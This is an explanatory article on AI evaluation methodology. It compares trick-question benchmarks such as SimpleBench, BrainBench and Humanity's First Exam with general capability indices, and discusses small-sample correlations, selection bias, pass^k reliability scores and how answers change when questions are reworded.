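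The car wash question has become less useful as a test because so many people have written about it. When Opper asked six models whether to walk or "take my car", all six said to take the car, although five of them had said walk in the 50-model poll. The new wording may have helped by drawing attention to the car. But Sonar Pro cited published accounts of the test and named models that had passed it. It evidently found the solution by searching the web, so its answer doesn't show whether it could have worked the solution out. A model without web access can learn the same solution from its training data.

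Despite the publicity, the question was still hard for most models by June, with nearly three quarters of the votes in the large poll wrong. Li and colleagues warn that the question's popularity may have raised scores on their own scenarios. Their paired questions partly guard against this, because a model that has only learned to say "drive" when someone mentions a car wash will also wrongly tell the user to drive there for a gift card.

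## Trick-question scores compared with general capability scores

The car wash question covers one situation, and a model's answer can change between runs. A larger set of trick questions gives a steadier score to compare with general capability across many models.

SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test on which people with no specialist knowledge did better than all 13 models its team first tested. It covers space and time, social situations, and misleading wording. The test has 213 questions with six options each, according to Epoch AI's description, *SimpleBench*. Each model normally answers every question five times, and its score is its average accuracy. The prompt describes the model as an expert at reasoning that always picks "the most realistic answer", and for most models it includes an instruction to think step by step.

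A user who asks an everyday question gives no such hint and doesn't list the correct answer among six options, so either difference could raise a model's score above its accuracy in ordinary use. The leaderboard combines the three types of question in one score and doesn't show which wrong options the models chose, so it gives no lure share. GPT-4o mini had the lowest score, 10.7%, which is below the roughly 17% expected from guessing and suggests that some of the wrong options are tempting.

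The best SimpleBench scores have risen quickly. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, scored 41.7%. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the leaderboard with 76.4%, 14 points ahead of the next model. Anthropic's Claude Fable took the lead in June 2026 with 81.9%, according to Doroshenko, who tracks AI leaderboards in a newsletter. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) gives scores from 8 September: 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro, 83.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 82.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Tabbit, which makes a web browser, marks its page as unverified because it could not recheck the original, but its figures for Claude Fable 5 and for people match those on SimpleBench's site. If the September scores are right, the best models still miss about one question in seven.

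### The human baseline

People scored 83.7% on average, but only nine took the test. Tabbit reports that they were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, and that each answered 25 randomly selected questions. That makes 225 answers, or about one per question. If the answers were independent, the standard error would be about 2.5 percentage points. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because some people are better at such questions than others and nine people are a small sample.

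Claude Fable 5.1's lead of 2.9 points is therefore too small to show that it does better than people, and Claude Fable 5's deficit of 1.8 points is too small to show that it does worse. The 42-point gap between people and o1-preview is much too large to explain this way.

With only one answer per question, the team also can't tell which questions people find ambiguous. If several people had answered each question and most had chosen the same "wrong" option, the team would have had reason to check the official answer.

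### BrainBench

*BrainBench*, published by Yuzhe Tang in March 2026, presents 100 questions, five in each of 20 categories. Each category targets a particular mistake. One question asks whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 metres along the shore to have a boat repaired. Another asks whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the solution or call the provider. Other categories involve watching something from a place where it isn't visible, or taking an action after the chance has passed.

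Tang tested six models and ran two of them both with and without extended thinking. The models answered in their own words, and another language model marked the answers. The paper describes ten runs per question but gives each score out of 300, which works out to three runs per question.

Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking had the highest overall score, 80.3%, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had the lowest, 39.7% each. But the models with the highest overall scores did not lead every category. GPT-4o scored highest on questions where a word is easy to read too broadly or too narrowly, and on questions whose framing suggests a misleading pattern. GPT-4o mini scored highest on nested negations, with 73%, while GPT-5.4 with extended thinking scored lowest, with 47%. These category results are uncertain because a single question accounts for a fifth of a category's score. Models did best, averaging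 95%, on questions that test whether they underestimate exponential growth. Tang suggests that models have seen many such problems in training, including the lily-pads problem.

Every model got the same three questions wrong and another ten right every time. Questions about actions that defeat their own purpose appear in both groups, so the type of trap isn't enough to predict whether a model will avoid it.

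The three unsolved questions may reveal a weakness that all these models share, or they may be badly written. Testing them on people would help show which, but *BrainBench* has no human baseline. Tang calls the questions trivially easy for people and claims that everyone immediately sees the need to drive a rental car back to an agency across the street. That is doubtful, since 28.5% of the 10,000 people who answered the similar car wash question said to walk.

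### One ability behind many benchmarks

Comparing trick-question scores with general capability requires a measure of general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, set out a method for this when they asked whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything besides capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, language and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark to the same mean and variance. They then used principal component analysis, as Epoch AI did in the article described earlier, to combine the scores into one weighted sum:

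capability of model i = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

Here zᵢ₁ is the model's rescaled score on the first benchmark and w₁ is that benchmark's weight. Finally, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between this sum and the scores on each safety benchmark. A high correlation means the safety benchmark mostly ranks models by capability.

The weighted sum accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. The share was about half in Epoch AI's analysis, so it depends on which models and benchmarks are included. Ren and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.675 between pairs of capability benchmarks, and they regard anything below 0.4 as low. They also found it hard to predict which safety benchmarks would correlate with capability. The same may be true of trick questions, so their correlation with capability has to be measured.

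A single factor can account for many benchmark scores without being a single reasoning ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* fitted several statistical models to results from a public leaderboard. Ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which appeared to be a stand-in for the size of the language models. Similarly, among children aged 5 to 15, reading scores, arithmetic scores and shoe size would be closely correlated because all three increase with age.

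The study then fitted a statistical model in which a language model's size influences several abilities, which in turn influence its scores. The dominant factor disappeared in this version, which fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis and predicted scores on unseen tasks better than an approach based on principal components. If general capability largely reflects size, it should predict performance on trick questions only to the extent that larger models do better on them. In the studies of GPT-3 and of everyday choices, larger models often did no better.

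### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't require every model to take every benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the expected score of model m on benchmark b:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI estimates C, D and α together from the observed scores and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 an ECI of 150.

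SimpleBench is very likely one of the 41 benchmarks, because Epoch AI calculates the index from its own database of results, which includes SimpleBench. If so, any correlation between SimpleBench scores and the ECI is partly circular, since a good SimpleBench score raises a model's ECI. The effect should be small for a model with dozens of scores, but the index can include models with as few as four usable scores. Ren and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding the benchmark they were examining from the capability score.

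### The comparison

The rank correlation used here is Spearman's ρ. Each model gets a rank on both measures, and d is the difference between its two ranks. For n models without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The four newer models in *BrainBench*, without extended thinking, make a small example. The ECI values come from Epoch AI.

| Model | ECI | ECI rank | BrainBench score | BrainBench rank | d² |
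|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 156.2 | 1 | 70.7% | 4 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.6 | 2 | 77.3% | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 153.4 | 3 | 76.7% | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 142.9 | 4 | 74.3% | 3 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/60 = −0.2. Among these four models, higher capability appears to go with slightly lower BrainBench ranks. Adding GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which both have an ECI below 130 and share last place on BrainBench, raises ρ to 0.64. The order of the original four models hasn't changed, but the correlation rises because the two added models are much weaker on both measures.

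A correlation tends to shrink when the sample covers only a narrow range of ability, an effect statisticians call range restriction. In the ECI formula, WeirdML, one of Epoch AI's example benchmarks, has a slope of 0.08. Two models 20 ECI points apart, equally far above and below its difficulty, should therefore differ by about 38 percentage points. Two models 2 points apart should differ by only about 4, and chance in the choice of questions could easily reverse their order. On SimpleBench, which has 213 questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 3 points.

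Forty models appear in both SimpleBench's November 2025 leaderboard and Epoch AI's table, with each model counted once, at its best SimpleBench score. A few of the matched versions may differ slightly. The table below gives the correlation between their scores in the two sources. For comparison, it also gives correlations for two sets of traps from earlier sections, the everyday choices in which an object has to be present and the riddles whose trick had been removed.

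| Test | Number of models | Range of ECI | Rank correlation with ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleBench, all matched models | 40 | 127 to 153 | 0.83 |
| SimpleBench, ECI below 144 | 28 | 127 to 143 | 0.66 |
| SimpleBench, ECI above 144 | 12 | 144 to 153 | 0.45 |
| BrainBench, all models | 6 | 127 to 156 | 0.64 |
| BrainBench, newer models | 4 | 143 to 156 | −0.2 |
| Everyday choices | 9 | 131 to 156 | about 0.5 |
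| Altered riddles | 8 | 127 to 156 | −0.3 |

Over the full range, SimpleBench scores follow general capability closely, with a correlation of 0.83 with the ECI. Some of this agreement is circular because SimpleBench is one of the dozens of benchmarks that feed into the ECI. Epoch AI finds an even higher median correlation, 0.90, between the ECI and a group of its component benchmarks. Still, SimpleBench's own contribution to the index probably could not produce a correlation of 0.83 by itself. A buyer choosing between a model from 2024 and a more capable one from late 2025 could safely expect the newer model to do better on SimpleBench.

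The correlation of 0.45 among the 12 strongest models is much less useful. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.8. The correlation also changes quickly as new models appear, rising to 0.66 when Gemini 3.1 Pro (ECI 155.1, SimpleBench 79.6%) and Claude Fable 5 (ECI 161.0, SimpleBench 81.9%) are added. But both were at or near the top of the leaderboard in June 2026, and adding them without the new models that did worse may make the correlation look stronger than it is.

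Scores on the altered riddles show no sign of rising with ECI, even though the models span a wide range of ECI values. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had two of the three highest ECI values but the two lowest scores among these eight models. This fits the earlier finding that models more familiar with a riddle are more likely to repeat its solution when the trick has been removed. General capability may therefore help with one kind of trap but not another. Eight models are too few to be confident of this, especially since they answered without their thinking modes.

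### Models with the same capability

Some models with similar ECIs also score very differently on SimpleBench. OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet have ECIs of 141.4 and 141.8, but o3-mini scored 22.8% on SimpleBench and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 46.4%. OpenAI's o4-mini has a slightly higher ECI than the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it scored 38.7%, compared with 62.4% for Gemini. Both gaps are about 24 points, far more than the choice of questions could explain.

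The models that do much worse on SimpleBench than expected from their ECI are mostly small reasoning models, including o1-mini and GPT-OSS-120B. Their reasoning training may have improved their mathematics and coding, which count towards the ECI, more than their handling of everyday situations. The SimpleBench team hypothesizes a similar explanation for GPT-4o's low score. Size could also matter more for SimpleBench than for the ECI, but this is hard to check because companies rarely publish their models' sizes.

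Reasoning effort also complicates the comparison. According to Aigazine, Epoch AI began giving each model a single ECI in March 2026, based on the model's best results across settings. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.1 has an ECI of 149.8 whether its effort is set to none or high. Each SimpleBench score comes from one setting, which the leaderboard doesn't always show. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, is listed without one.

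In an older edition of the index, which scored each setting separately, Epoch AI gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an ECI of 142.5 with extended thinking and 138.1 without it. The 4.4-point difference is almost half the range covered by the 12 strongest models in the comparison. If SimpleBench tested a model without extended thinking, the model's current ECI overstates the capability available during the test. The setting may have a smaller effect on SimpleBench scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 46.4% with thinking and 44.9% without, and o1 scored 40.1% at high effort and 36.7% at medium.

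The ECI values are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for Claude Opus 4.1 (141.7 to 150.5) and GPT-5 Pro (147.4 to 157.3) overlap. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 60.0% on SimpleBench and GPT-5 Pro scored 61.6%, so neither the difference in capability nor the difference on trick questions is well established.

### How small samples mislead

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested models on R-Judge, in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and decides which are unsafe. Among the first nine models, the share of safe records that a model correctly recognised had a correlation of 0.85 with its score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. When they expanded the sample to 20 models, the correlation fell to 0.16.

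The other result compared that share with how well models avoided carrying out harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but 0.02 across 18. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The comparisons above with six, eight or nine models could easily mislead in the same way.

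In the study of everyday choices, scores have a correlation of about 0.5 with ECI across the nine models whose ECI is known. GPT-5.4 has the highest ECI of the nine but the second-lowest score, and leaving it out raises the correlation above 0.9. There is no good reason to exclude it, though its ECI is based on its best settings and the study may have used weaker ones.

Models from the same company aren't independent evidence either, since they probably share data and training methods. When Wang and colleagues left out one developer at a time, their 18-model correlation varied from −0.22 to 0.39. *BrainBench* includes only two developers. Its smallest Claude model did better than GPT-5.4 without extended thinking, even though the Claude model's ECI is 13 points lower. That result might only reflect one difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's training, so it may be weaker evidence against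 capability as a predictor than it seems.

The choice of score also affected Wang and colleagues' results. Across the same 20 models, R-Judge's main score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, while the share of safe records correctly identified had a correlation of 0.16. The main score mostly rewards finding unsafe records. A program that called every record unsafe would get 0.69 out of 1, a higher score than five of the 21 models they tested. More capable models were better at identifying unsafe records but hardly better at identifying safe ones.

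The paired everyday choices showed that a model can score better on a test made up only of trick questions by suspecting tricks. Neither SimpleBench nor BrainBench reports results on matched controls, so a correlation between their scores and general capability could partly reflect a greater tendency among more capable models to suspect tricks.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

Designers of trick questions usually look for ones that models get wrong. Tang drew BrainBench's categories from model failures reported in earlier research, online collections of AI mistakes and his own trials. Epoch AI writes that SimpleBench's designers meant the questions to be hard for the models of the time.

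Keeping only the questions that a particular model missed lowers scores and can also distort rankings. Suppose a designer writes 1,000 questions, and a strong model answers 900 correctly and a weaker one 800. The designer keeps only the 100 questions that the strong model missed. If the strong model makes the same mistakes again, it now scores 0%. If the weaker model's mistakes are unrelated to the strong model's, it still scores about 80% and ranks higher, because the designer used the strong model to choose the questions.

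If the designer instead keeps only questions that both models miss, both score close to zero, and the difference between them disappears. In a larger group of models, either method can hide a real correlation between trick-question scores and general capability.

Selection can also make a correlation look too strong. If SimpleBench's designers kept questions because models from 2024 failed them, those models' scores are artificially low. Models released in 2025 weren't used to select questions, and they also have higher ECI values. Some of the correlation of 0.83 may therefore come from how the questions were selected. Selection can't explain the whole rise in scores, because scores also rose among models released long after the test, from 62.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76.4% for Gemini 3 Pro.

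Defenders of such tests can reply that the tests are meant to find faults, not to estimate how common they are. Tang presents *BrainBench* as a diagnostic tool for finding where models fail. Collecting hard cases makes sense for that purpose, since a random sample would consist mostly of questions that every model answers correctly. If the three unsolved questions are sound, they are worth a developer's attention even if users rarely ask anything like them.

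This is a good defence of the tests, but it also limits what their scores mean. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about a fifth of BrainBench's questions even with extended thinking, but that doesn't imply it would miss a fifth of users' everyday questions. To estimate that everyday error rate, researchers would have to collect questions without checking which ones models fail, for example by sampling at random from real conversations.

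## Repeated runs and small changes of wording

When Wunderlich asked 53 models the car wash question ten times each, GPT-5 answered "drive" seven times and "walk" three times. Whether that is good enough depends on the use. One right answer in several attempts is enough for someone who can recognise it, but a company that lets a model answer customers unsupervised needs every answer to be right. Researchers use different scores for these two needs.

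Suppose a model answers the same question n times, and c of the answers are correct. Then

pass@1 = c/n

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, which is zero if k is larger than n. pass@1 is the share of single attempts that are correct. pass@k estimates the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, and pass^k estimates the probability that all k are.

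For example, if a model gets five of six runs right, its pass@1 is 5/6, or 0.83. For k = 4, there are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs. Every choice includes a correct answer because only one run is wrong, so pass@4 is 1. Only 5 of the 15 choices leave out the wrong run, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 0.33. The table gives all the possible results for six runs.

| Correct runs out of six | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
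|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising c/n to the power k is simpler but overestimates reliability on average. For five correct runs out of six, it gives 0.48 instead of 0.33. Suppose a model is right half the time, so the true probability of two correct answers in a row is 0.25, and a researcher runs it twice. Squaring c/n gives 1 a quarter of the time, 0.25 half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.375. The formula for pass^2 gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages the correct 0.25.

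GPT-5 answered correctly in seven of ten runs, which gives a pass@4 of 1 and a pass^4 of 0.17. Kimi K2.5 was right in five of ten, which gives a pass@4 of 0.98 and a pass^4 of 0.02. Both models would almost certainly find the right answer at least once in four attempts, but neither could be relied on to find it in all four.

### What an average leaves out

These scores are averages over all the questions in a test, so the same score can come from very different patterns of errors. Suppose a test contains families of four related questions, and a model answers each question four times with a pass@1 of 97%. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.97, the model gets all 16 answers in a family right with probability 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. If it instead always succeeds on 97% of the families and always fails on the other 3%, it gets all 16 right in 97% of families.

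Requiring 16 correct answers also magnifies small differences in accuracy. If errors are independent, a model with 96% accuracy would complete 52% of families, and one with 98% accuracy would complete 72%. A 20-point gap on such a test may therefore reflect only a 2-point gap in accuracy, rather than a difference in consistency that would remain if the models were equally accurate.

### Humanity's First Exam

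Google DeepMind published a test of this kind on 24 November 2026. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanity's First Exam* that most benchmarks measure the hardest tasks a model can do (its ceiling) and neglect how reliably it does easy ones (its floor). Their exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Of these families, 79 combine text with images and 57 contain only text, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. In one prompt, the model must count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of an image have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

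The researchers began with social media posts that showed new models making elementary mistakes. They expanded these into a pilot set of 500 prompts, identified the skills each prompt required, and arrived at 23 basic skills. For each skill they wrote new questions, called seeds. Each seed had to test a single skill, be easy to explain, and require no expert knowledge. Failing it also had to look absurd for a capable model.

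At least one of five models also had to get the seed wrong at least once in four attempts. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in May and June 2026. They ended up with 321 suitable seeds, and the finished exam covers 20 of the 23 skills.

Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that each seed prompt in the final set was given to four people, and at least three answered it correctly. Each seed belongs to a family with three other prompts, which change its wording, objects or layout but keep its logic. The researchers ran each prompt six times, with no system prompt, web search or code.

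The exam's family pass^4 score is the probability that a model completes a family, which means getting all four prompts right on four attempts each. With six runs per prompt, multiplying the pass^4 values of the four prompts gives an estimate of this score. If a model makes one mistake in a family's 24 runs, its accuracy is 96%, but its family pass^4 is 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.33, or 33%.

The researchers tested 18 models. The best five had a pass@1 between 96% and 98% and a family pass@4 of 100%, which means they could solve every family given several attempts. But their family pass^4 scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, averaging 85.8%. The difference between family pass@4 and family pass^4, which the researchers call the Family Reliability Gap, ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the 18 models.

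Faisal gives results for some of the models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with a pass@1 of 97.8% and a family pass^4 of 92.4%. Family pass^4 was 80.5% for Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and 18.6% for the weakest model.

If Astra's errors had been independent, a pass@1 of 97.8% would have given a family pass^4 of about 70%. Its actual score was much higher, so its errors must have been concentrated in a small number of families. But it didn't always fail on those families, because its family pass@4 was 100%. For example, Astra may have gotten slightly more than a quarter of its answers wrong in 8% of the families and made no mistakes in the rest.

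A family score alone doesn't show whether a model's errors are confined to one prompt, so results for each prompt are also needed. A model's family pass^4 is zero if it always misses one of the four prompts, but also if it answers each of the four correctly in only three of six runs. In the first case, something about that version of the question probably causes the failure, and a developer could look for it. In the second, the model is unreliable on the skill itself.

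With 136 families, the scores are also fairly uncertain. The standard error is about 2 percentage points for a family score of 92.4% and about 3 points for one of 80.5%. Rojas reports that the researchers calculated their margins of error by bootstrap, recomputing the score for 10,000 random samples of families. They drew whole families because a model that fails on one prompt is likely to fail on related prompts, so 544 prompts provide less information than 544 unrelated questions would.

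The exam doesn't show that people are more reliable than the best models. Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, according to Faisal, which is lower than Astra's pass@1. If their errors were independent, they would get all 16 answers right in only about 21% of families. Their errors are probably not independent, and some may be slips they would catch on a second look. But nobody has reported a human family pass^4, so the actual rate is unknown.

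### How far the exam bears on traps

Most errors in the exam are perceptual rather than intuitive. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. Rojas breaks this down further, attributing 31% of wrong answers to misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% to miscounting objects. A model that counts five mugs instead of four has misread the picture rather than followed a wrong answer suggested by the question.

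Some of the text questions are closer to trick questions. Thirteen families, with 52 prompts, test what the researchers call constraint satisfaction. These prompts give a strict instruction about what to leave out or how to format the answer, so the model has to suppress what it would naturally write. This resembles resisting an intuitive wrong answer, because the instruction rules out a likely response. Four more families cover common sense and basic physics, and two cover cause and effect. Together, these 19 families make up 14% of the exam.

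The researchers collected five kinds of failure from social media, including false-premise questions. As with the semantic illusions discussed earlier, a model that simply answers such a question has accepted its false premise.

Kelly and colleagues also looked at whether models did better when they reasoned for longer. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks. This may be because a model that misreads an image bases every later step on the misreading, whereas with text it can check its first answer against the prompt. The result is mildly encouraging for traps, since most of them are text. However, the text and symbolic tasks include arithmetic and mechanical symbol manipulation, where writing out steps helps even without a lure, so the result doesn't show how much extra reasoning helps against lures in particular.

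Reasoning effort also complicates comparisons between models. Rojas (2026) notes in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the researchers tested each model at particular reasoning settings, and that other settings could change the ranking.

Because the researchers kept only seeds that at least one model had failed, the exam overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, as other tests of this kind do. But a seed needed only one wrong answer among the panel's 20 to be kept. If every model on the panel had a 97% chance of answering a question correctly, the question would still get at least one wrong answer, and so be kept, 46% of the time. Many seeds may therefore be questions that the panel usually got right. A seed that only the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite missed also provides little evidence about stronger models.

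The filter could also exaggerate progress. In *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, Google states that models made significant progress on the exam over the previous six months. As with SimpleBench, part of that improvement may come from how the seeds were chosen, because the newest models were not used to choose them.

All the exam's authors work for Google, which develops some of the models it ranks. The results don't obviously favour Google's models, since two OpenAI models had the highest pass@1 scores and Google's flagship came 12 points behind Astra on family pass^4. Only 112 of the 544 prompts are public, which makes it harder for developers to train on the exam but also prevents outsiders from checking most of the questions and answers for mistakes. A wrong answer in the key would make every model fail that question's whole family.

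### The same question in other words

In most families of Humanity's First Exam, the variants may change the objects or layout, so they are new questions with the same logic. Other researchers change only the wording, which isolates one source of inconsistency. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this with 13 models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. They took 152 to 1,129 questions from each of four benchmarks: SimpleQA (factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), and GSM8K and MATH-500 (mathematics problems).

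GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question. The researchers discarded paraphrases that shared at least 80% of their words with the original, then used two checks to remove any whose meaning had changed. The first used a language model to judge whether both versions asked for exactly the same information. The second used a smaller model, trained to recognise logical implication, to check that each version implied the other. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed with the result in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

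The models answered with deterministic decoding, which is meant to give the same output for the same input, so that differences between answers would come from the wording. For each question, the researchers compared the model's result on the original wording with its most common result across all versions. Their "mismatch rate" is the share of questions where the two differ. They also counted the questions where the result varied between wordings.

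Rewording the questions usually changed accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points, but individual results changed far more often. The result on the original wording differed from the most common result for up to 23% of questions, and up to 47% of questions received conflicting results. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 52.3% on the original wordings and half a point higher when counting its most common result for each question. Yet these two results differed on 16.5% of the questions, and 30.8% had conflicting results. Slightly more questions went from wrong to right than from right to wrong, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the average.

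On the factual benchmarks, the researchers graded each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so results could conflict without any of them being correct. GPT-3.5 had conflicting results on 39.8% of SimpleQA questions, although it answered only 9.1% of the original questions correctly. Many of those conflicts must have been between an incorrect answer and a response graded as not attempted, which is a less worrying kind of inconsistency.

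On GSM8K, all 13 models scored lower on average on the paraphrased problems than on the originals, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. GPT-4.1 fell from 94.0% to 89.7%. Possible reasons are that the models had seen the original problems in training and that some paraphrases were flawed. If the reviewers were right about the pairs they rejected, a few per cent of the paraphrases may have changed the problem, and a model that correctly solved the changed problem would have been marked wrong. Flawed paraphrases could explain a noticeable part of a 4-point drop, but not conflicts on nearly half of the questions.

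### Accessibility profiles

In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the same group then asked whether models with equal accuracy differ in consistency. They define a question's accessibility, A, as the probability that a model answers a randomly chosen equivalent wording correctly. If a model gets eight of ten wordings right, the estimate of A is 0.8. They call a question reliable for a model that gets every tested wording right, absent for a model that gets none right, and brittle otherwise. A model's accessibility profile is the distribution of A across a benchmark's questions.

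From this profile, one can calculate two scores for k randomly chosen wordings:

Access@k = average of 1 − (1 − A)ᵏ

Reliable@k = average of Aᵏ

Access@k is the probability that the model answers correctly on at least one of k wordings of a question, and Reliable@k is the probability that it answers correctly on all k. They correspond to pass@k and pass^k, which use repeated runs instead of different wordings.

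Suppose one model has an accessibility of 0.8 on every question, and another has an accessibility of 1 on 80% of the questions and 0 on the rest. Both average 80%. If each question is asked in five wordings, the first model gets at least one right almost every time, but gets all five right only 33% of the time. The second model scores 80% on both measures. The second model is better unless the user can try again, in which case the first is better.

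With two wordings, Access@2 and Reliable@2 always add up to twice the model's average accessibility, because 1 − (1 − A)² + A² = 2A for any question. If two models have the same average, the one that is ahead on Access@2 must be behind on Reliable@2 by the same amount.

For larger k, Faghih and colleagues compare the models' reliability curves, which plot the share of questions whose accessibility is at least τ, for every τ from 0 to 1. The area under the curve equals the average accessibility. In the example, the first model's curve stays at 100% up to τ = 0.8 and then drops to zero, while the second model's curve stays at 80% throughout. They prove that if two models have the same average and their curves cross only once, the model whose curve is higher after the crossing does at least as well on Reliable@k for every k, and no better on Access@k.

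They tested more than 20 models on the four benchmarks from their earlier study plus MMLU and BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software tools correctly. Each question had at least five validated wordings. The models were mostly small or medium-sized, and none used a thinking mode in the main comparison. The median share of brittle questions was 55% on TruthfulQA, 37% on MMLU, between 20% and 24% on GSM8K, MATH-500 and BFCL, and 6% on SimpleQA, where most questions were too hard for every model in any wording.

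Of the six benchmarks, TruthfulQA comes closest to testing models on traps, because its questions have popular wrong answers. It also had by far the most brittle questions, so the phrasing of a question may strongly affect whether a model repeats a misconception. But the models give open-ended answers that other language models grade, so inconsistent grading may account for some of the brittleness.

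The researchers found that models with similar accuracy differed clearly in consistency. Four models had GSM8K accuracies within 2.8 points of each other, but the share of questions they answered correctly in every wording differed by up to 11.1 points. On BFCL, GPT-5.4-Mini and the small open model Qwen-3 1.7B had nearly the same average accessibility. When each question was given in five wordings, GPT-5.4-Mini answered all five correctly more often than Qwen-3 1.7B, by 9.6 points, but answered at least one correctly less often, by 6.8 points.

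Among 118 pairs of models whose average accessibility differed by at most 2 points, 53% changed places depending on whether the researchers used Access@5 or Reliable@5. The size of the differences matters more than this percentage, because the formula for two wordings makes such reversals unavoidable when the averages are equal. Only 11 of the 118 pairs had large reversals, in which one model led by more than 2 points on Access@5 and the other led by more than 2 points on Reliable@5.

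Ranking all the models on a benchmark by accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking them by reliability, the share of questions they answered correctly in every wording. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.83 to 0.93. This is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders, so 0.83 means that about 91% of pairs agree. But among pairs whose accuracies were within 3 points, the more accurate model was less reliable 24% of the time. As with SimpleBench and the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score separates strong models from weak ones but is a poor guide for choosing between models with similar scores.

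### Wording and chance

A model's answers can vary even if the wording stays the same, so some of the inconsistency between paraphrases might be ordinary randomness. To separate the effect of wording from randomness, Faghih and colleagues tested four models on three benchmarks, using seven wordings of each question and running each wording five times. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, two answers differed in correctness 17.2% of the time if the wordings were different and 6.6% of the time if the wording was the same. In the remaining combination, the model answered only about 1% of the questions correctly, so its answers could rarely differ in correctness.

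Five attempts with five different wordings were also 1.1 to 9.7 points more likely to include a correct answer than five attempts with one wording, but 0.5 to 11.3 points less likely to be all correct. Researchers who calculate pass^k by repeating one prompt will therefore tend to overestimate how reliable the model is for people who each phrase the question in their own way. Wunderlich used a single wording for all ten runs of the car wash question, so even the models that got ten out of ten might have failed with another wording. Opper's later polls suggest that models that fail with one wording can also succeed with another, since several that had said to walk changed their answer when the question mentioned taking the car.

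A model's result on the original wording of a benchmark question can also misrepresent how it usually handles that question. On TruthfulQA, for a median of 15.3% of the questions, the model's result on the original wording was the opposite of its result on most equivalent wordings. Someone who tried each question in only one form could therefore be misled about whether roughly one in seven will trap the model.

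Faghih and colleagues also compared models before and after changes that should improve them. Moving to a larger model in the same family made 24% of GSM8K questions more accessible on average and 5% less accessible. On MMLU, turning on thinking mode in the Qwen3 models lowered accuracy by only 3.0 points on average. But it made 32% of the questions less accessible and 25% more accessible, and the share that the models answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9 points. These are small models from 2025, and Kelly and colleagues' results suggest the opposite for current models on text tasks. Still, the Qwen3 result is a reason to test a reasoning mode's consistency separately from its accuracy.

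### Consistently wrong

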